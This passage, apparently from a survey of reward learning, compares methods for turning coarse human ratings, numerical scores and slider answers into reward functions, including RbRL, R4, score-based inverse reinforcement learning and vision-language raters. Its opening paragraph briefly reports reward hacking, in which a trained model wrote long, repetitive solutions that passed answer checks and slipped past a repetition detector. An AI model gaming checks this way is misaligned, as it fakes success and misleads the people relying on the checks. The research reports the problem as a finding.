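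A model can also exploit checks on the final result. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which combined answer checks with doubled step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating such solutions as wrong did not help much, because the model produced forms of repetition that the repetition detector missed.

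Combining the two is therefore attractive when both kinds of judgement are available. Step labels can speed up learning where a person can tell good steps from bad ones, and judgements of whole runs can show when step rewards have stopped tracking success. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this for mathematics, where a program can check the answer with almost no effort. The case is weaker when a person has to watch every run to the end.

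None of these studies has the same people judge both single steps and whole runs. Efroni and colleagues, Lancewicki and Mansour, Jia and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues prove theorems about idealised feedback, and Elahi and colleagues simulate their ratings. The language-model experiments compare human labels, or a model trained on them, with automatic answer checks. A direct test would give the same raters the same recordings and the same scale, ask for step ratings in one session and whole-run ratings in another, and compare agents trained on each kind of rating, with equal rating time for both. It would also show whether people's scores for whole runs are close to the sum of their step scores, as most of the theory assumes.

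## Turning coarse ratings into a reward function

A person who rates a run "good" does not say how much reward it deserves. Before an agent can learn from such labels, a program has to find a reward function that gives "good" runs more reward than "neutral" ones, and "neutral" runs more than "bad" ones. White and colleagues developed a method for this called rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL). Several later methods extend it or replace part of it.

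### From predicted returns to rating probabilities

RbRL trains a reward model on rated segments. For each segment, the program adds up the model's predicted rewards, with discounting, to get a predicted return $\hat R$. It then rescales these returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\hat R - \hat R_{\min}}{\hat R_{\max} - \hat R_{\min}} .$$

The program then sets the boundaries between classes on this scale so that each class contains as many segments as the rater put in it. Suppose a person has rated three segments bad, four neutral and three good, and the model's rescaled returns for the ten segments are 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The first boundary goes halfway between the third and fourth returns, at 0.3, and the second halfway between the seventh and eighth, at 0.7. If a stricter rater had called seven of the segments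 bad, the first boundary would be at 0.7. Raters can therefore use the classes in very different proportions.

The class sizes now match, but individual segments may still be in the wrong class. The segment with a return of 0.6 falls in the neutral range even if the rater called it bad. To measure such mismatches, the program calculates the probability that the rater would put a segment in class $i$:

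$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}} .$$

Here $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class, and $k$ sets how sharply the probabilities change with the return. The exponent is positive only if the return lies between the two boundaries, so the class that contains the return gets the highest probability. The table shows the calculation for a return of 0.6 with $k$ = 30.

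| Class | Range | Exponent | Probability | Loss if the rater chose this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.3 | −30 × 0.6 × 0.3 = −5.4 | 0.002 | 6.4 |
| Neutral | 0.3 to 0.7 | −30 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0.9 | 0.889 | 0.1 |
| Good | 0.7 to 1 | −30 × (−0.1) × (−0.4) = −1.2 | 0.109 | 2.2 |

The last column is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the rater's class. The program adds up this loss over all rated segments and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total. The adjustment raises this segment's return relative to the others if the rater called it good, and lowers it if the rater called it bad.

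Ratings can express absolute quality, which preferences cannot, but RbRL uses only part of this information. Adding a constant to every step's reward, or doubling every reward, does not change the rescaled returns of segments of equal length. The loss therefore does not determine whether a bad segment should earn a negative or a small positive reward. This does no harm in simulated walking tasks where every run lasts equally long, but in tasks that end at a goal, extra reward for every step favours longer runs.

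### Whether the loss takes order into account

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that cross-entropy treats the classes as independent and ignores their order, so the loss does not reflect that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1.

The objection doesn't apply to RbRL because it calculates all its class probabilities from a single number, the return. It would apply to an ordinary classifier with a separate output for each class. In the example, neutral is the most likely class, and "bad" and "good" are each one class away from it. Yet the loss is 6.4 for "bad" and 2.2 for "good", because 0.6 is much closer to the good range. The effect is clearer for a return of 0.9, which is in the good range. The loss is then about 4.2 if the rater said "neutral" and 16.8 if the rater said "bad".

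The order of the classes enters through the odds between neighbouring classes. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

$$\ln \frac{Q_{i+1}}{Q_i} = k\,(B_{i+2} - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1}) .$$

Of two neighbouring classes, the higher becomes more likely as the return rises, and the two are equally likely at the boundary between them. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reviews *adjacent-categories* models, which statisticians use for ordered data and which also work with the odds between neighbouring categories.

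How much the order matters depends on $k$. With $k$ = 1, the three probabilities in the example would be about 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34, and the losses for "bad" and "good" would be 1.2 and 1.1. Wu and colleagues set $k$ to 30. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) recommend a value near 1, which gave the best average result in four of their six tests of the original formula. Their tests used simulated ratings, and changing $k$ often made only a small difference compared with the variation in the results.

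To make the model use the size of the ratings, Wu and colleagues add a second task. The program converts each rating $y$ into a target return and penalises the squared difference between this target and the predicted return. The target is

$$\ln\Big(1 + \alpha \sum_t y\Big) ,$$

where the sum adds the rating once for each step of the segment, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. For a 50-step segment, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give targets of 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The formula therefore treats the difference between the two lowest classes as almost five times as large as the next one. No rater supplied that spacing, so this part of the method treats ordinal labels as quantities on a scale that the researchers chose.

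The program learns how much weight to give each task by minimising

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \ln \lambda_1 + \frac{L_{\text{target}}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \ln \lambda_2 ,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy and $L_{\text{target}}$ is the squared error. For a given loss, the best $\lambda^2$ equals that loss, so the task that the model currently does better gets more weight.

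Wu and colleagues tested the method in six simulated control tasks, with two to six classes and ten runs of each version. It did better than RbRL, and it beat an agent trained on the task's own reward when the number of classes was suitable. These gains show that the second task helps with simulated ratings. They do not show that RbRL ignores order, because the fixed targets may help for another reason, such as giving the reward model a stable scale.

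*RoboDemo* (2026), which concerns long robot manipulation tasks, builds order into the loss more directly. It turns a grade from 1 to 5 into four yes-or-no questions: is the grade above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4? The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} \text{BCE}\big(\sigma(r - \theta_m),\, \mathbf{1}[y > m]\big) ,$$

where $r$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability, and BCE is the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no answer. The program learns the four thresholds $\theta_m$ together with the score, with the constraint that they increase. If the thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, a segment with a score of 2 most likely has a grade of 4. A grade of 5 would then give a loss of about 0.4, and a grade of 1 would give 2.4.

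### Differences within a class

A coarse rating does not distinguish between two segments in the same class, and RbRL tends to erase the difference between their predicted returns. In the example, suppose two neutral segments have true returns of 0.4 and 0.6. A model that predicts these returns has a loss of 0.12 for each. A model that predicts 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.03 for each, so training favours the less accurate model.

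Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor make this criticism in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, saying the loss pulls every segment towards the middle of its class. This is roughly right for the inner classes, but in the lowest and highest classes the formula pushes returns towards the ends of the scale. For a segment rated good, the formula gives that rating a probability of about 96% at a return of 0.85, the middle of the class's range, and 99.8% at 1. The criticism still holds, because in both cases the loss pushes the returns within a class closer together.

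White and colleagues recognise that RbRL may learn a less refined reward function than one learned from preferences. They suggest using ratings for fast initial learning, then comparing pairs of segments to add finer distinctions. *RoboDemo* trains on grades and pairwise preferences at the same time, using both to adjust the same predicted score.

### Ranking without boundaries

R4, the method that Kharyal and colleagues propose, uses no class boundaries. The program picks one trajectory from each class and calculates their predicted returns. It then ranks the trajectories from 0 for the lowest return to $n-1$ for the highest, where $n$ is the number of classes. If the reward model is right, each trajectory's rank equals its rating. The loss is the average squared difference:

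$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \big(\text{rank}(\tau_i) - \text{rating}(\tau_i)\big)^2 .$$

In their example, three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} = \frac{2}{3} .$$

To reduce it, the program has to raise the return of the first trajectory above that of the third. Ordinary ranks do not help, because they stay the same until one return overtakes the other and then jump. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually as two returns approach each other and so indicate which way to adjust the rewards. The program repeats the procedure 64 times before each update, each time with a new selection of trajectories.

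Without boundaries, two neutral trajectories can have different returns as long as both returns lie between those of the bad and good trajectories. Raters can also add or merge classes during training, which suits people whose standards change as the agent improves. Kharyal and colleagues count the boundaries as extra settings that R4 avoids, although White and colleagues' program calculates the boundaries from the ratings.

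Picking one trajectory from each class gives rare and common ratings equal influence. This prevents many bad segments from dominating training, but it can give a single label too much weight. If a rater puts only one trajectory in the top class, that trajectory appears in every comparison, and a mistake in its label affects all of them.

### What R4 guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimizes R4's loss if and only if it ranks every trajectory in a higher rating class above every trajectory in a lower one. RbRL has no such guarantee, because its loss can be lower for the model that predicts 0.5 for both neutral segments than for the rater's true reward function.

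The proof assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function and sorts trajectories by return without mistakes. It also assumes that the reward model can represent this function and that the ranks are exact. A second theorem relaxes the last condition and allows each rank to be wrong by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2n} - 2}{n - 2} .$$

The limit is about 0.45 for three classes and 0.29 for twelve.

Even under these assumptions, R4 does not necessarily find the true reward function. If three trajectories have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, returns of 1, 2 and 3 fit them perfectly, and so do returns of 1, 2 and 100. An agent choosing between the middle trajectory for certain and a gamble between the worst and the best could act differently under these two reward functions. More ratings narrow the possibilities only where they separate trajectories that earlier ratings did not.

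For raters who make mistakes, Kharyal and colleagues offer a weaker argument. If a trajectory's rating varies, the expected loss is lowest when its rank equals its average rating:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{rank} - \text{rating})^2\big] = (\text{rank} - \text{average rating})^2 + \text{variance} .$$

Suppose a rater labels a good trajectory "neutral" 40% of the time and "good" the rest of the time. If "neutral" counts as 1 and "good" as 2, the trajectory's average rating is 1.6, which is still higher than the average of 1 for a trajectory always rated "neutral". The trajectories stay in the right order as long as better ones receive higher ratings on average. This explains why R4 might tolerate errors, but it does not extend the theorem to noisy ratings, because the calculation ignores how errors affect which trajectories the program compares.

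In a simulated test, Kharyal and colleagues raised or lowered the ratings of a share of the trajectories by one class. R4 performed about as well with 80% of the labels changed as RbRL did with 10% changed. The test covered one task, a pendulum with two joints, and the errors were as likely to be too high as too low. Errors from a rater who consistently misjudges one type of behaviour would be harder to handle.

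R4 also did better with accurate simulated ratings. Kharyal and colleagues first compared the two losses on the same fixed sets of rated trajectories, the fairest test of the loss itself. In each of three tasks, R4 was significantly better in either final performance or performance over all of training. For a simulated running robot, the average final returns were 3,638 for R4 and 1,746 for RbRL, but with five runs each and wide variation, this difference was not significant.

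A second set of tests, on six tasks, collected ratings while the agent learned. In four of the tasks, R4 ended with significantly higher returns than RbRL and three preference-based methods. R4 also used its own schedule for requesting ratings and its own way of choosing segments in these tests, so the higher returns cannot be attributed to the loss alone. The simulated ratings were also not always coarse. In one walking task, the program sorted the first 40 segments into 16 classes and later ones into 10.

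The better agent did not always have the more accurate reward model. In a running task, R4's agent earned a reward of about 748, compared with 464 for the preference method PEBBLE. But PEBBLE's learned reward ranked trajectories more like the true reward did, scoring 0.88 to R4's 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The comparison is less exact because each score was based on trajectories from that method's own training.

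### Pushing the agent away from low-rated behaviour

RbRL and R4 use ratings only to learn rewards. *RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) also uses them to change the policy directly. It stores the segments from every rating class except the highest, then summarises each group, and the agent's current behaviour, as a bell-shaped distribution described by averages and correlations. During training, the agent gets a penalty for resembling these lower-rated groups.

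The weight of the penalty halves with each better class. With four classes, it is 1 for "very bad", 0.5 for "bad" and 0.25 for "good", and "very good" segments carry no penalty. The method thus uses the absolute meaning of the labels. But a failed run may contain many useful movements, and a summary of the whole group does not separate them from the mistake.

The table shows the average returns over ten runs for each number of rating classes, which Wu and colleagues report for simulated ratings. HalfCheetah and Walker are simulated two-legged robots, and Quadruped is a simulated four-legged robot.

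| Task | Method | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RbRL | 163 | 239 | 205 | 235 |
| HalfCheetah | RbRL2.0 | 201 | 227 | 183 | 206 |
| Walker | RbRL | 633 | 606 | 723 | 798 |
| Walker | RbRL2.0 | 724 | 742 | 754 | 825 |
| Quadruped | RbRL | 454 | 308 | 228 | 200 |
| Quadruped | RbRL2.0 | 420 | 477 | 742 (doubtful) | 307 |

The penalty helped in Walker with every number of classes, but not in HalfCheetah with four or more. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement in Quadruped as consistent, although their figures show a slightly lower return with three classes. The figure of 742 for five classes is probably a copying error, because both it and its margin of error match those for Walker with four classes to two decimal places.

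### How many classes to use

More classes give the reward model more information but don't always improve performance. With RbRL, performance in Walker generally improved with each added class, but the return in Quadruped fell by more than half between three and six classes. White and colleagues had found the same contrast in their original simulations, where RbRL beat pairwise preferences with five or six classes in Walker, but with two or three in Quadruped.

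Rose and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original method, found the opposite for Quadruped. Six classes did better than two at all five values of $k$ they tested. With $k$ = 1, for example, the average return was 478 for six classes and 149 for two. Both teams used 2,000 simulated ratings, so the best number of classes seems to depend on other settings as well as on the task.

One such setting is where the rater draws the lines. Rose and colleagues varied the thresholds of their simulated rater in a running task and found that this changed performance. They also tried an alternative formula that uses only the distance between a return and the middle of each class:

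$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - M_i)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - M_j)^2}}, \qquad M_i = \frac{B_i + B_{i+1}}{2} .$$

If all classes are equally wide, this gives the same probabilities as the original formula. Otherwise it favours wide classes less. In the earlier example, the probability of "neutral" falls from 0.889 to 0.826, and that of "good" rises from 0.109 to 0.171. Performance varied less with the rater's thresholds under this formula, though the best value of $k$ varied more between tasks.

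Uneven class sizes may explain why adding classes can hurt performance. At the start of training, the agent moves almost at random, so most segments deserve a low rating. With six classes, the upper ones may contain few or no examples, so the reward model learns little about how they differ. R4 always compares one trajectory from each class. This may be why its performance in a simulated reaching task hardly changed with the number of classes, while RbRL's changed considerably.

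Evidence from comparisons also supports using finer levels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) found that reward models became more accurate as the labels went from two levels to three and then to five. Those labels expressed how strongly one answer was preferred to another, so the result does not show how many levels to use when rating a single trajectory.

### Experiments with human raters

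White and colleagues directly tested how many classes a person should use only once, with a single rater who was also one of the researchers. This expert rated segments of a simulated robot's running using two to eight classes, and the researchers trained three agents for each number of classes. Agents trained with three to seven classes did better than those trained with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that with too many classes, a person can no longer attach a clear meaning to each one. That is plausible, but with one expert rater, one task and three runs per number of classes, the result is weak evidence about the best number for other people.

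Their main user study had 20 participants who did not know the tasks. Each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, in random order. The clips were one to two seconds long. Seven participants taught a simulated robot to run, seven taught another to swim and six taught a third to do a backflip.

Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 preferences. In the running task, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, which White and colleagues attribute to pairs of very similar clips. But each preference covers two clips, so participants judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating.

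Every participant used only two classes, "good" and "bad", so the result does not show how fast people would rate with five or seven classes, where they would have to choose between neighbouring levels. It also does not show that adding a level improves learning.

Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on preferences in the running task, and as well or better in the swimming task. When White and colleagues looked only at the three most successful participants, agents trained on ratings did clearly better in both tasks, but selecting people by their results weakens that comparison. The backflip had no numerical measure of success, so the researchers watched videos of the best agent from each method and judged that the one trained on ratings did a better backflip.

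Participants generally found rating less demanding and less discouraging than comparing, and they thought they had done the task better when rating. But they liked the two methods equally, and one participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

The R4 study let people choose how many classes to use. Eight participants rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, clips of a one-legged hopping robot, or both. They could extend their scale whenever they saw a clip that was better or worse than any before it, and could skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 classes, with averages of 6.2 for the arm and 6.6 for the hopping robot.

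Kharyal and colleagues then trained reward models on 100 of each participant's ratings, once with R4 and once with RbRL. The table shows the average final returns. Higher returns are better, even when they are negative.

| Task | Participants | R4 | RbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopping | 6 | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The participants used their scales very differently, and some put only one clip in a class. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. In the reaching task, R4 still did almost as well with their ratings as with simulated ones. This result is better evidence for the method than the simulations are, because human mistakes may not follow the pattern a programmer chooses.

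In a survey, participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Kharyal and colleagues added the survey partway through the study, so the first three participants did not fill it in. None of the participants gave preferences or numerical scores, so the survey does not show whether rating was easier than those methods. All but one participant listed expertise in a field of computing, and three worked in reinforcement learning. People without a computing background might find the task harder.

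Neither study tested whether coarse ratings are better than numerical scores. White and colleagues compared ratings with preferences, while Kharyal and colleagues compared two ways of learning from the same ratings. The simulated studies of R4, RbRL2.0 and the multi-task method also compared ratings with preferences, with other ways of using ratings, or with the task's own reward.

### Vision-language models as raters

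A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can replace a person in rating an agent's behaviour. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for this. The model receives a description of the task, analyses what the images show, and then chooses a rating. In the robot-arm tasks, it rated single images, so each coarse rating applied to one state rather than a trajectory.

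RbRL was unstable with these ratings, partly because so many were "bad". When a training batch contained only one class, the program could not place useful boundaries. Luu and colleagues therefore made sure each batch included every class and gave more weight to the rare ones.

They also changed the loss to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Their loss is $2(1 - Q_c)$, where $Q_c$ is the probability the model gives the labeled class, so it is at most 2. In the example with a return of 0.6, a "bad" label gives a loss of 2.0 and a "good" label gives 1.8, compared with 6.4 and 2.2 under cross-entropy. This keeps one badly wrong label from dominating training, but the loss also distinguishes less between small and large errors.

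With these changes, the method had the highest success rate in six of seven simulated tests. One of the methods it was compared with learned from the same model's pairwise preferences, using the same number of queries. Four classes performed worse than two or three. Two worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the outcome is clear, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be partly open. Each result comes from three runs with a model that is now several generations old.

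*VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model often misclassified failed robot runs as successful when giving yes-or-no ratings. The researchers reduced these false successes by counting a run as successful only if the model assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8, which kept the output binary. They checked this on 40 runs that people had labelled.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes. Each model rated whole episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The most accurate model, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, differed from the human-checked ratings by an average of 0.67 levels. OpenAI's GPT-5, a much larger general model, differed by 0.81. Newer models may well do better.

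Lee and colleagues then used ratings directly as the reward at the end of each episode, so the agent treated the five levels as quantities. They trained a real robot arm on two tasks and compared the results with those from training on a person's judgement of success or failure.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human, success or failure | 75% | 90% |
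| RoboReward model, 1 to 5 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 1 to 5 | 10% | 45% |

The percentages are success rates over 20 attempts. The person's two-level reward worked better than either model's five-level rating, so extra levels did not make up for less accurate judgement. However, the experiment changed both the rater and the scale, so it does not show how well a person's five-level ratings would have worked.

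A separate simulation by Lee and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the rating scale. They trained reward models on the same kind of episodes with three types of label: success or failure, five levels of progress, and a continuous progress score from 0 to 1. Agents learned about equally fast with the five-level and continuous rewards, and clearly more slowly with the binary one. But agents that received the simulator's true success-or-failure signal also learned quickly, so the binary scale seems to have made the reward model harder to train, since labels for partial progress provide more information about what leads to success.

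The simulator supplied all the labels, so the continuous scores contained no human error. Lee and colleagues chose five levels for their dataset partly because they expected people to use them more consistently than a continuous scale, but this experiment did not test that expectation.

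## Turning numerical scores into a reward function

When a person scores each run out of 10, a program can do without class boundaries and ranks and treat the score itself as the run's return. It then looks for the reward function whose predicted returns come closest to the scores:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_i \Big( v_i - \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_{i,t}) \Big)^2 .$$

Here $v_i$ is the score for run $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the state at step $t$ of that run. This is ordinary regression, and setting γ = 1 gives the least-squares method of Efroni and colleagues.

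### What the squared error assumes

A cleaning robot can dust a shelf, sweep the floor or mop it. A person scores three of its runs, then scores the same runs again a month later.

| Run | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Dust two shelves | 2 | 6 |
| Dust one shelf and sweep | 5 | 7 |
| Sweep and mop | 9 | 9 |

With γ = 1, the first scores give a reward of 1 for dusting, 4 for sweeping and 5 for mopping. The second scores give 3, 4 and 5. Both sets of scores rank the runs the same way, and the three rewards are in the same order. But if the robot has time either to mop or to dust two shelves, it will mop under the first reward function (a return of 5 against 2) and dust under the second (6 against 5).

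If the person has merely become more lenient toward poor runs, the robot has changed its behaviour for no good reason. A loss that uses only the order of the scores, such as R4's, would have been unaffected by the new scores. But it also would not have distinguished between the two reward functions, because both rank the three runs correctly. The gaps between scores provide the information needed to choose between them, but only if equal gaps represent equal differences in quality.

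Regression also assumes that the scoring scale has a fixed zero. If the person adds a point to each of the first scores, making them 3, 6 and 10, all three rewards rise by 0.5. This does no harm while every run has two steps, but in a task that ends at a goal, the increase favours longer runs. If the scored runs differ in length, the extra point also distorts the rewards relative to each other, because it adds more to each step of a short run than of a long one. The program could estimate the extra point as one more unknown, but only if the runs differ in length.

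Finally, squared error is suited to raters whose mistakes are about the same size across the whole scale. If a rater scores failures precisely but middling runs imprecisely, squared error still gives both kinds of score equal weight. Mistakes at the ends of the scale also go in only one direction. A perfect run can't score above 10 out of 10, so its average score will be below 10 if the rater sometimes marks it down.

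### The first score-based methods

Inverse reinforcement learning normally infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) instead had the expert score completed runs. Any person or system can produce these runs, including a system already in use.

They describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The score for a run $h$ is then

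$$v = \theta \cdot \mu(h) + \text{error}, \qquad \mu(h) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) ,$$

so the program has to find only one weight per feature. If the errors average out to zero, the squared error of the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sigma^2 d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of scored runs and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the scores vary by mistake. Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many runs.

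El Asri and colleagues tested the method on 50 randomly generated tasks with 100 states each. A simulated expert scored each run by taking its return, which was between 0 and 10, adding an error with a standard deviation of 1, and rounding to a whole number. The learned policies came closer to the best possible ones as the number of runs rose from 100 to 1,000. With 500 runs, performance was good when errors were small and declined as their standard deviation rose towards 5.

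They also compared the score-based method with two that learn from demonstrations alone. To match it with 500 runs, one needed a demonstrator that acted optimally in about 80% of states, and the other needed about 55%. Scores are therefore most useful when the recorded behaviour is poor.

The practical test was a telephone-style system that negotiates appointments by voice. Users had rated 1,734 conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers fitted a model to these ratings and used it to score simulated conversations, from which the system learned a reward function. With 1,500 simulated conversations, the learned policy had a predicted rating of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a handwritten policy. The average conversation fell from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but the measure of task completion also fell, from 0.88 to 0.79. No users rated the learned policy, so the gain depends on whether the fitted model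 correctly predicts how they would rate shorter conversations with lower task completion.

Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, asked how much bad scores can cost. Let $\delta$ be the largest scoring mistake and $\varepsilon$ the largest gap between a score and the fitted return. They prove that the learned policy loses at most

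$$2(\delta + \varepsilon)$$

compared with the best one. If no score is wrong by more than 1 point and the fit misses none by more than 0.5, the loss is at most 3 points of return. The guarantee holds only if the feature totals of both policies are averages of those in the scored runs. A policy that does something no scored run did may lose more.

Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, with high rewards for roads and low ones for trees. After 30 random runs scored on only five evenly spaced levels, the learned policy achieved more than 80% of the best possible value. In another test, random errors changed each score by up to 100%, and nine runs were enough to reach almost 80%. These percentages slightly overstate the method's performance, because they shifted the rewards to make the lowest one zero, so even a poor policy scores above 0%.

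The errors in the second test were proportional to the scores, which suggests that regression can still work when errors vary in size. But in all these experiments, a program supplied the scores and spaced the levels evenly, so the experiments do not test what happens when a person's 5 is much closer to 6 than to 4.

### Converting scores into comparisons

The adaptive method of Liu and colleagues uses the scores to label the better run in each pair, then trains the reward model with the formula for pairwise preferences instead of fitting the scores directly. Because it keeps all scored runs, it can compare each new one with every earlier one, so 300 scores yield 44,850 pairs. These pairs are not independent, though, and one wrong score affects 299 of them.

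To allow for mistakes, the program makes the label less certain when the scores are close. For two runs with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the label for the better run is

$$\tilde\mu = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{(|s_i - s_j| + 2)^2} .$$

The reward model learns to predict this number as the probability that the person prefers the better run. The table applies the formula to the cleaning robot.

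| Better run | Worse run | Label from first scores | Label from second scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust one shelf and sweep | Dust two shelves | 0.980 | 0.944 |
| Sweep and mop | Dust one shelf and sweep | 0.986 | 0.969 |
| Sweep and mop | Dust two shelves | 0.994 | 0.980 |

The rescoring that reversed the robot's choice under regression hardly changes these labels. The size of the score gap still has some influence. To match the labels exactly, the predicted returns would have to differ by about 2.8 for a one-point gap and 5.1 for a seven-point gap, which is less than twice as much.

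With the constant of 2 that Liu and colleagues use, the label stays above 0.875 for any two different scores, although they describe it as approaching 0.5 when scores are similar. A half-point gap, which could easily be a rating mistake, gives a label of 0.92.

The program also chooses which runs to show the rater. It groups new runs by predicted return and picks one from the centre of each group, so the rater sees runs of varying quality. When it forms pairs for training, it picks highly scored runs more often, which helps the model learn what good behaviour looks like. A run scored 8 is eight times as likely to be chosen as one scored 4.

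In four simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way did as well as or better than agents trained with PEBBLE, although PEBBLE received more than three times as many judgements. The saving in viewing time is much smaller, because each score required watching a run of up to 300 steps, and three PEBBLE comparisons, each of two 50-step segments, also required watching 300 steps.

To imitate human mistakes, Liu and colleagues added random errors to the scores in two of the tasks and rounded the results to the nearest half point. With smaller errors (a variance of 0.4), the adaptive labels worked better than both fully certain labels and labels with the same uncertainty for every pair. With larger errors (a variance of 0.8), they still worked best for pressing a button, but had no advantage over fully certain labels for a simulated running robot. All three versions learned from comparisons,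 so the test does not show how well regression on the same scores would have worked.

The program shows human raters four earlier runs and their scores next to the new one. Two are the runs with predicted returns closest to the new run's, and the other two are those in which the robot moved most similarly. The rater can revise the earlier scores or skip a run that is hard to judge. Seeing the earlier runs should make scoring more consistent, since the rater can check what kind of run they gave a 6 before. It could also pull scores towards the reward model's estimate, because that estimate determines two of the four examples.

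People tried the system on the button-pressing task, and about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. Liu and colleagues first mention two users and later describe learning curves for four, so the number of participants is unclear. Either way, the test shows only that the method can work with human scores. It did not include a version without the reference runs, so their effect is unknown.

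### A slider between two runs

The slider in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* measures strength of preference directly. The person watches two runs, P and Q, and moves the slider towards the better one. The far ends mean a strong preference and the middle means none. In the model, the slider position is

$$\psi = \frac{R_P - R_Q}{\beta} ,$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the person's rewards for the two runs, and $\beta$ is the difference at which that person pushes the slider all the way.

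The slider's position depends only on a difference in reward, so the method needs no fixed zero. The program also estimates $\beta$ for each person along with the reward function. If two people agree that P is 3 points better, but one has a $\beta$ of 5 and the other a $\beta$ of 10, the first will put the slider at 0.6 and the second at 0.3, and the program can learn the same reward from both. The method still assumes equal intervals, because it models the slider's position as proportional to the difference.

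A slider answer can give the program much more information than a choice. If someone chooses mopping over dusting two shelves, the program learns only that mopping is worth more than twice as much as dusting one shelf. With a slider set at 0.3 and $\beta$ equal to 10, the program learns that the difference in reward between the two options is 3, apart from errors.

In simulated driving with ten features, the slider led to more accurate reward functions than a choice between "P", "Q" and "about equal". Two user studies then compared the two kinds of feedback on a robot arm that serves drinks. Participants watched the robot online and answered ten questions with each method. The program picked pairs of runs either at random or by estimating which would be most informative. The table shows how well the learned reward function predicted ten further slider answers (closer to zero is better) and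 how well the resulting behaviour suited the participants, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Participants | Pairs | Feedback | Prediction (log-likelihood) | Rating of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Random | Three options | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 18 | Random | Slider | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 | Informative | Slider | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 14 | Informative | Three options | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| 14 | Informative | Slider | −28.8 | 4.5 |

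The slider clearly improved prediction in both studies, but the differences in how much people liked the robot's behaviour were not significant. The task had only 120 possible runs, so ten answers of either kind may have been enough to find a good run. A more accurate reward function would matter more in a task where the robot has to choose among many imperfect options.

The further questions also used the slider, which might have favoured the reward functions learned from it. The researchers checked this in the first study by mixing slider and three-option questions, and the slider kept its advantage. Participants found the three options easier, giving them average ratings of 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8 and 3.6 for the slider. They did not find the slider more expressive.

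People were also much less precise than the main simulation assumed. On a slider from −1 to 1, the simulation used errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, but a pilot study with three people suggested 0.35. An answer of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence even of which run the person preferred.

### Ratings and preferences for language models

Some developers of language models train a reward model by regression on ratings of single answers, and others train it on preferences between two answers. Until 2024 it was hard to tell which worked better, because the rating and preference datasets contained different questions and answers.

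Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences for the same pairs of answers. Annotators rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After the researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, 7,118 preferences remained.

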